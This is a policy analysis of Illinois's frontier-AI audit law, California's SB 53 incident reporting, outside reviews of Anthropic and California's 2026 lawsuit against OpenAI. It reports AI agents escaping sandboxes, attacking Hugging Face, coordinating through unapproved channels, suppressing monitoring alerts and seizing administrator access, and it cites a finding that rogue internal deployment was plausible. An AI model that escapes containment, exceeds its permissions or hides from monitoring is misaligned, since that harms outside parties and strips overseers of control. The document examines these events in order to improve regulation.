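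Most of the Act uses the same template as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main difference is the audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a significant new obligation with no counterpart in California or New York. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) mentions a one-time audit in New York, but the amended RAISE Act does not require one.

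### How the bill passed

The state Senate approved the bill 52 to 5 in May, and the House approved it 110 to 0 the following week, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it throughout, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. A year earlier, California legislators had dropped a similar audit requirement from SB 53 while narrowing the bill to address opposition.

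OpenAI had previously backed a separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophic harm if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Under the Illinois Act, by contrast, an auditor and the attorney general can hold a developer to the promises in its published safety documents.

The Act expressly preserves rights and remedies under other laws, but private citizens can't sue for a violation of the Act itself. If a model contributed to someone's death, the family could still sue the developer under ordinary injury law, and might use a critical audit report as evidence.

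The two companies had little reason to fight the audit. California had already made their frameworks binding, an audit costs little for a company with over $500 million in revenue, and their competitors must pay for one too. CBS News reported that amendments also addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supported the audit. These amendments covered the auditor's qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, still objected to the audit.

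### When each duty begins

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but legislators postponed the framework and the audit by a year:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, summaries of internal-use risk, whistleblower rules, ownership statements and fees |
| January 1, 2028 | Frontier AI frameworks and yearly audits |
| January 1, 2029 | The state's first yearly report on incidents |

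A company that becomes a large frontier developer after 2028 has 90 days before the audit duty applies. For example, a frontier developer that first passes $500 million in revenue in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and the audit duty would apply from about the start of April.

The delay affects the first audit more than the frameworks, where it makes little difference because California already requires them. Under Illinois law, a company's duties to follow its framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, so an auditor hired that January would have almost no conduct to examine. The Act doesn't specify what period an audit must cover or when the auditor must finish. A company could hire its first auditor late in 2028, and the public might not see the report until well into 2029.

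### How the audit works

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm with no such specialists on staff could qualify if it had worked with outside ones.

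The company must then give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The company can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on company premises, forbidding copies, or restricting notes.

The auditor must determine whether the company has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the Act. That section covers transparency reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and misleading statements as well as frontier AI frameworks, though DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the section on frameworks. An auditor would therefore check whether the company had published an accurate report with each new model and kept the promises in its framework.

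The Act's rules on incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. An auditor who discovered that the company had hidden a critical safety incident would have to mention it only if the company had promised in its framework to report such incidents or had made a misleading statement about this one. The Act's main whistleblower rule also wouldn't protect an employee who tipped off the auditor, because it doesn't list auditors among the people to whom staff may report, though the state's amended Whistleblower Act might.

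The report must describe any material deviations, explain why they happened and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have the power to do their jobs. The report lists the audit's methods, personnel and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act still lets the company redact it. The attorney general would probably have to open an investigation to see the full text. The company must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

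Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. They apply if a large developer fails to have the audit done, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework. An auditor who finds that a developer broke its framework therefore gives the attorney general a signed account of a violation. The developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

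A federal rule could eventually replace the Illinois audit. Illinois must let developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires incident reports and outside audits at least as demanding as the state's. California's equivalent clause covers only incident reporting.

### What an auditor could conclude

Suppose an invented company, Northlake, promises in its framework that outside biologists will test each new frontier model and that its safety committee will read their findings before approving the release. Northlake releases three models in 2028. The auditor asks for the biologists' contracts and reports, the committee's minutes and the release records.

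Northlake kept its promise for the first model. The biologists delivered their report two weeks before release and, according to the minutes, the committee discussed it.

The biologists tested an early version of the second model. Northlake then trained it for another month and released it without a new test. Northlake kept its promise only if the released version counts as the model the biologists tested. If the framework doesn't settle this, two competent auditors could reach different conclusions, much as OpenAI and the Midas Project did over the words "in conjunction with".

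The report on the third model arrived six days after the release. Northlake broke its promise, so the auditor should describe this as a material deviation and recommend a fix, such as having the release system wait for the committee's approval. If Northlake wrote in its transparency report that outside experts had tested the model before release, that statement was also false. An outsider could have read the framework and the transparency report without discovering either violation.

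The auditor could not conclude from these records that any of the models was safe. The biologists might have found that the first model gave expert help with a pathogen, and the committee might have approved it anyway. Northlake would still have complied unless it had promised to stop a release after such a finding. The third model might be harmless even though Northlake released it too early. The auditor also couldn't fault a weak test if the framework set no minimum standard. Northlake could keep its promise by having two biologists work for a weekend instead of 20 for a month.

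Financial audits have a similar limit. An auditor's approval means that a company's accounts fairly describe its finances, but the company may still be close to bankruptcy. Passing an AI audit likewise means only that the company has done roughly what it said it would do. That is useful to know because the disclosure laws depend on companies keeping promises that outsiders can't check.

Testing the models can reveal dangers that checking paperwork would not. For its *Progress Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people's knowledge. All four companies could have had this problem even if they had kept every promise in their frameworks.

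### What outside reviewers have found at Anthropic

No one has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois law, so the best evidence on how much an outside reviewer can discover comes from voluntary reviews. METR published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, and its level of access differed greatly between them.

In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models automating AI research. METR said Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's earlier research had shown that people answering such surveys often judge the effect of AI poorly. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

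An October review was much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that the reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not veto the review or redact any of it, but readers had to rely on the company's restraint.

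METR's other review of the August report, published on November 5, dealt with a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development by the time it reaches the threshold, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

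In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

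In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but left out its doubts about a number that determines which safeguards it should have in place. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

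METR's own figures are uncertain. In a broader assessment, it judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. One analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The review is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic left out uncertainty than that it published a wrong number.

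Over 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR's view of what might slow further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A reviewer who saw only the first batch of documents might have published a different conclusion.

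In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a model will miss a lot. Access to the model's internal workings allows stronger tests, and documents about how the company built and tested the model let auditors examine the process. Illinois guarantees access to the documents but doesn't clearly guarantee access to the model, which auditors checking compliance need less.

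The terms of METR's assessment differ from those of an Illinois audit in several ways:

| | METR's assessment of research speed | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Anthropic invited METR | The law requires it every year |
| Main question | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? | Did the company substantially comply with section 10? |
| Access | Anthropic could refuse individual requests | All materials reasonably necessary |
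| Payment | None | The company pays |
| Redactions | By Anthropic, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on them | By the company, which must describe their type and the reason for them |

An Illinois auditor might not have examined the threshold, because it comes from Anthropic's voluntary policy rather than its legal framework. But section 10 also forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. An auditor with both versions of the August report could have asked whether the public wording was misleading. Anthropic could have replied that the wording was reasonable and in good faith, which is a defense under the Act.

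### When the client pays

Access is of little use if the auditor has a reason to ignore what it finds. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. An auditor in that position knows a critical report could cost it far more than one audit fee.

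Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, put a committee of the client's directors in charge of hiring the auditor, and required the lead partner to rotate off an account after five years. It also created a national board that inspects audit firms and can punish them.

Illinois has copied only part of this system. It forbids auditors from having a financial interest in the company or receiving payments that depend on the audit's result, but it has no rotation rule, no rule on who inside the company chooses the auditor, and no inspectors to review the auditor's work. It also doesn't define "financial interest". The term clearly includes shares, but a court would have to decide whether it includes a large consulting contract.

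The ban on result-based payment leaves in place the auditor's strongest incentive to be lenient, which is the prospect of being rehired. A developer can pay the full fee for a critical report and hire a more lenient auditor the next year. The small number of developers makes this worse. If six companies need an audit, an auditor with two of them as clients loses half its income from this work when one leaves.

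An experiment in India suggests that changing who chooses and pays the auditor can make a large difference. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors became about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

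The effect might be smaller for AI companies, because a judgment about a vague promise is harder to recheck than a pollution measurement. But many facts in an AI audit, such as when a test report arrived, are as easy to recheck as a pollution measurement. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act, so legislators could extend those fees to pay auditors the state assigns.

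An auditor that takes no money from AI companies may still depend on them. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR needs their cooperation to do its work, and Anthropic could decline to invite it back. The November review shows that an organization in that position can still publish an unwelcome finding. A legal right of access would make such findings depend less on a company's goodwill.

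### The objections to mandatory audits

Few organizations have audited a frontier developer. After legal staff and a working group of legislators looked into the supply of auditors, Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, said that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. The postponement to 2028 gives firms time to recruit, and a handful of companies don't need many auditors. A shortage of expertise is still likely, because the people best qualified to question a company's safety tests mostly work for AI companies or for small nonprofits like METR. In September 2026, California passed a law that lets the state approve auditors' credentials.

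TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. This is only partly true of a compliance audit, because some findings, such as that a report arrived six days late, don't require a national standard. Accountants have long checked whether clients complied with contracts and regulations, and their methods for gathering and recording evidence would also work at Northlake.

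The objection is stronger for vague promises. If a company promises to use outside testers "where appropriate", the auditor has to guess what that means or accept the company's own view. California's abandoned 2025 clause would have required the auditor to list unclear promises. Illinois doesn't require this, although an auditor could do it voluntarily. Requiring the list would have been an easy way to discourage vagueness, since the company would have had to publish it.

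Audits also create a security risk, because each auditor is another party that could leak a company's secrets or lose them to hackers. Illinois lets companies require auditors to use reading rooms and limit the notes they take. But an auditor with few notes can't easily defend a disputed finding, and nobody can later check how the auditor reached it. Financial auditors of US public companies must keep their working papers for seven years, partly so that inspectors can review them.

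Publication raises the same conflict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

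That concern is reasonable, but it justifies withholding details from the public, not from the government. Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests, so officials could hold them without having to release them. But the Act lets companies give officials the same redacted copy they publish. If a company redacts the evidence behind its auditor's conclusions, the state will have to trust an auditor the company chose and paid.

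## July to November 2026: escaped AI agents and the limits of incident reporting

An Illinois auditor will review a company's conduct once a year, but a state needs to know sooner if a model is out of control. SB 53 therefore requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, normally within 15 days. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. News outlets reported that SB 53 did not apply to the attack. That is correct for three of the law's four definitions of an incident, but it is much less clear whether the attack met the fourth. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack under older, more general laws.

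### What a developer must report

Under the text in AGORA, any of these events is a critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The event doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior.

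The first and third definitions require someone to be injured. A single minor injury is enough, but other kinds of damage don't count, however large. Because of how the law defines catastrophic risk, the second definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Only the fourth can apply before a model has harmed anyone, so it is the only one intended to capture near misses.

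A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If an escaped agent is moving through a hospital's network but has not yet hurt anyone, SB 53 sets no deadline for warning the hospital or the police, unless the agent deceived its developer in the way the fourth definition describes.

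Both deadlines also depend on the company noticing the problem. A developer that monitors its agents closely will have to report incidents that a developer with poor monitoring may never discover.

The report can be very short. It must give the date of the event, explain why the event qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement", and specify whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. The statute doesn't require the developer to explain the cause, name the victims or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

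Every frontier developer must report incidents, although only large ones face a penalty if they don't. Members of the public can also file reports. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A company that is attacked could file a public report, but it would have to explain why the event qualifies as an incident. The company might not know that the attacker was an AI model, let alone whether the model had deceived its developer.

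The reports are exempt from public-records requests. Cal OES and the attorney general can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

New York defines an incident in much the same way as California, and Illinois based most of its law on the same template. Both give companies 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days. In New York, the 72 hours can start as soon as a company has enough evidence to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days start when the company "discovers" the incident, which the statute doesn't define, so a company whose lawyers are still debating whether an event qualifies could argue that the 15 days haven't begun.

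The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 1, 2027, so only California's could have applied to the events of July. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped if the attack fell outside the definition of a reportable incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems and taken more than 17,000 actions. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

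OpenAI had been measuring how good the models were at hacking. To get an accurate result, it had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, and it relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said they did this because Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. METR, which investigated in August, thought the models were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the environment or attack a real company.

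The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents acting together, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

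The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

The first three definitions don't fit the attack. The first and third require a death or an injury, and no account of the attack mentions one, although OpenAI had clearly lost control of its models. The second requires harm on a catastrophic scale, which the attack didn't cause.

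SB 53's fourth definition of an incident covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, except in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED left out this definition when it reported that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also read the exception too broadly when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability, not to elicit such deception.

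An earlier test of Anthropic's Mythos model is closer to what the exception describes. A researcher challenged the model to break out of an isolated system and send a message, and it did. The model then went beyond the request and found a way to reach the wider internet, so a company and a regulator could disagree about how much of its behavior the exception covers.

OpenAI could reply that the escape happened during a hacking test, which is designed to make a model defeat security controls. But on that reading, a developer testing a model's ability to hack could turn off the model's safeguards, lose control of it and never have to report the escape under the fourth definition. The legislature more likely meant to exempt only behavior that companies had deliberately provoked.

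Even if the exception does not apply, the attack must meet the rest of the definition:

| Requirement | Evidence that the attack met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer | The agents coordinated through channels that OpenAI had not approved | Avoiding notice is not necessarily deception, and the main target was Hugging Face |
| It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | The agents left the environment that OpenAI had built to contain them | Little, if the techniques were deceptive |
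| The way it did so demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents attacked a real company without human direction | The attack caused nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |

OpenAI's own statements support the state on the last requirement of the fourth definition, that the model's conduct demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. The catastrophe itself need not have occurred. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents without proper safeguards can work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. SB 53 lists autonomous cyberattacks and escape from control among the ways a model can contribute to a catastrophe.

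Deception is the hardest requirement to meet, and the statute doesn't define "deceptive techniques". A court would need OpenAI's detailed records to decide whether the agents acted more like a burglar who shows a guard a forged badge, which is deception, or one who climbs through an open window, which is not. On the public evidence, OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had no duty to report, but the law did not clearly exempt it.

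A later discovery may fit the definition better. According to the state's complaint, as quoted by the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Hiding an alert from the people who rely on it is much closer to deception than finding a gap in a barrier. If the agents did this in ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The conduct would still have to demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

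Nobody outside OpenAI and the government can tell whether the company reported either event to Cal OES, because the reports are confidential. OpenAI told Bloomberg only that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face attack. The public would see any report it filed only as part of the anonymized yearly summary that Cal OES must produce from January 2027.

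### Similar escapes at other companies

In July, KQED pointed out that other developers might have had similar incidents without revealing them. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

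The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement led other companies to search their records, or made it less embarrassing to admit what they had found. OpenAI was also under some pressure to disclose, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and traced it to an automated attacker. If OpenAI had stayed silent about its role, someone else might have discovered it.

Companies were slower to disclose breakouts when there was less outside pressure. They often did so weeks or months after the event, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026). A 15-day deadline would have produced much earlier warnings if the law had covered these events and the companies had noticed them. Voluntary reporting seems to work best for events that outsiders would probably find anyway, where a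 state needs it least.

On September 16, OpenAI published its own rules for disclosing incidents and promised to lean toward transparency "even when significance is uncertain", which goes further than anything SB 53 requires. But OpenAI can change these rules as freely as its other voluntary policies unless it adds them to the framework that SB 53 enforces.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

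On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. The change would require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

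The monitoring duty would fix a weakness in SB 53, whose reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident. OpenAI learned of the July attack from the victim. A company that had to monitor its models during training would have more incidents to report, and could not put off the deadline by failing to look for them.

It is less clear that SB 53 needed an amendment to cover unreleased models. Its definition of a critical safety incident doesn't mention release, and the report form includes a question about whether the event involved internal use. A model still in training is a harder case, because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. An explicit rule would prevent a company from arguing that such a model doesn't count.

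OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow in a different way. It covers only conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data. The attack on Hugging Face would qualify, and the word "could" might bring in near misses. But the definition would leave out several dangerous events:

- An agent shuts down another company's website without reading any private data.
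- Agents take over the developer's own systems. The state alleges that this happened at OpenAI, where agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.
- A model escapes onto the internet but doesn't touch anyone's secrets. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a different unreleased model had left its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The last two would give a regulator early evidence that a company was losing control of its models. If the definition covered only harm to third parties, the regulator would not get that evidence until the agents had harmed someone outside the company.

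The main objection to the request was the cost to smaller rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, argued that the extra staff, technology and internal reviews would slow startups down. This could create a regulatory "moat" around companies like OpenAI, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI had made a similar argument in its 2025 letter to Newsom, when it wanted fewer state requirements. In August 2026 it acknowledged that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

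Legislators could avoid much of this problem by applying the monitoring duty only to large frontier developers, as SB 53 already does with its framework requirement. A startup with less than $500 million in revenue would then have no new duties. The exemption would be risky, though, because a small company's agents can break into a hospital as easily as a large company's can.

Applying the duty to every frontier developer would also be easier to defend than Kimura's argument implies. Training a model above the compute threshold is very expensive, and a company that can pay for it can probably afford to record what its agents do and check the records. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI against its competitors.

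OpenAI had a commercial interest in the request, which came a month after an attack that had damaged its reputation. Both facts are reasons for legislators to write the definition of an incident themselves, but they don't make monitoring a worse idea. OpenAI made the request in the final days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether any changes could pass in time. California has since proposed its own new definition of an incident.

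### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and business arms, along with up to 100 others the state may name later. Reuters describes the suit as the first by a state over the summer's cyberattacks.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. To prove that a statement was fraudulent under this law, the state generally has to show that the statement was likely to mislead the public, not that the company meant to lie.

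The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal concept for conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing put people and organizations across California at risk, and that this harm outweighs the tests' social value, according to the International Business Times UK.

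The nuisance claim may be difficult to prove because the attack at the center of this case hit one company, whereas lead paint was in a vast number of homes. The state can cite other incidents, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June. It also argues that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control. A court would have to decide whether that risk counts as affecting "a considerable number" of people now.

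The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. The state could still rely on a breach of SB 53 without making a separate claim, because the Unfair Competition Law lets it treat a violation of almost any other law as an "unlawful" practice.

Two of the state's allegations, that OpenAI broke its own policies and misled the public about safety, also resemble violations of SB 53. So OpenAI may have violated other parts of the law even if it had no duty to report the July attack. Journalists who wrote that the whole affair fell outside SB 53 missed this possibility.

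Bonta had practical reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 would have required the state to connect OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk, or to show that OpenAI had broken a specific promise in its framework. It also allows only fines, but the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to test its models safely.

That order matters more than the penalties, which are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000. The state could ask for much more by counting each person misled by OpenAI's statements as a separate violation.

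The complaint alleges that OpenAI recently told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, NPR reports. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The International Business Times UK cautions that the events are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and a company that used a narrower definition of lost control would have reported fewer.

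The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta's office says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint as calling OpenAI's public statements about the attack "self-serving". A coalition of state attorneys general has separately demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

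OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google support its point that the problem is common, but they don't address the allegations that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards or withheld information from investigators. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

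### How much companies should have to report

If OpenAI's figure is roughly right, either the fourth definition misses most of what a regulator would want to know about loss of control, or companies are interpreting it very narrowly. The simplest remedy would be to require a report whenever a developer loses control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A regulator could then see whether escapes were becoming more common and whether the same weakness appeared at several companies. It could also warn likely victims. Hugging Face might have been better prepared in July if a state had learned of the earlier escapes and passed on a warning.

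But a broad rule could make the important reports hard to find among trivial ones. A large developer can owe up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, so its lawyers would probably tell it to report anything doubtful. It might then file the same form for an agent that opened the wrong folder as for one that attacked a company. If six companies each had 80 events to report, Cal OES would have to review 480 reports, and the number would grow as companies ran more agents. An agency with enough AI specialists could manage that many, but Cal OES mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

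A narrow rule has a worse flaw, because it lets companies decide which events must be reported. Cal OES can set aside an unimportant report, but it can't examine an event it never hears about. The July attack was hard to classify even after weeks of public investigation, and a company classifying such an event privately has a strong incentive to choose the interpretation that doesn't require a report.

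Legislators could reduce the volume by requiring individual reports only for serious events. A developer would report within days if an agent entered an outside system without permission, disabled monitoring or gained control of critical company systems. For lesser losses of control, it would only have to include a count and a brief description in the internal-use summary that large developers already send Cal OES, normally every three months. Officials could ask for details if the count rose suddenly. Keeping the count would add little work, because a company needs it to manage its own risks.

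Companies will also be less willing to report if their reports become evidence against them. OpenAI told the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control, and that figure became one of the most quoted parts of a lawsuit against the company. Other developers may respond by defining loss of control more narrowly or by keeping fewer records.

Aviation regulators faced the same problem. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional mistake to NASA's confidential system within ten days. California could offer developers similar protection for prompt and complete reports of near misses, while keeping penalties for harm, recklessness and concealment. The state would give up some chances to punish companies but would learn about more escapes before the agents reached another company, as they did Hugging Face.

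## September to November 2026: California regulates AI auditors and considers compulsory verification

In late August 2026, while OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, legislators were finishing two bills on AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed both on September 9. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 lets the state approve some of them as independent verification organizations. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. On September 18, Newsom told officials to study whether outside checks should be compulsory, and in November the state published recommendations that go well beyond any existing state law on frontier AI.

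### The two laws about auditors

By July 2026, California legislators had removed outside audits from SB 53 and from bills on health care AI and companion chatbots, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups had given a reason for this in a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, which called the existing supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and asked that auditors have credentials, clear standards and consequences for misconduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules on who may carry them out and how. The two laws supply some of those rules.

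From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone who hasn't registered from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit", according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines this term as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Because this definition describes a compliance audit, a group that only tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would probably not have to register.

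A registered auditor must not seek or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. It also must not do the audit if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It must give the company a report with a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the registry's website, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. Once registration is compulsory, an auditor removed from the registry will no longer be able to do these audits in California.

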